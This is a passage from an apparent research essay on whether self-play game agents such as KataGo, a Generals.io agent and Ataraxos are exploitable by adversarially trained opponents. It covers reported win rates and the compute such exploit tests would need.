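KataGo learns by imitating its own search rather than by PPO, so these results concern self-play more than the update rule. The problem they reveal also differs from the cycling in matching pennies, because Go players see the whole board and take turns, and therefore don't need to randomise. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an agent that plays only opponents of equal strength explores too little and never learns to judge the positions that the adversary creates. A run can therefore improve steadily without approaching equilibrium. In Ataraxos's training, later versions generally beat earlier ones, which is evidence against large-scale cycling but not against weaknesses of this kind.

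### The missing test of the two new systems

Neither the Generals.io paper nor the Ataraxos paper reports testing its agent against an adversary trained to exploit it. Such tests are practical in games with hidden information. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained DQN opponents against frozen versions of an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The opponents' winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against the later versions, so the agent had become harder to exploit but was not at equilibrium.

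The test would take little compute for Generals.io. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with at most 14% of the compute used to train its target. The final Generals.io agent took 672 GPU-hours to train, so the same limit would be 94 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for the filtering experiment.

Ataraxos is harder to attack at full strength. Its self-play games average nearly 1,300 moves, and each searched move takes about 1.26 seconds, so one game against it would use around 13 minutes of GPU time. An adversary would have to train against the network without search, and might then fail against the full system. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won 81% of its games when its victim searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the victim searched 4,096.
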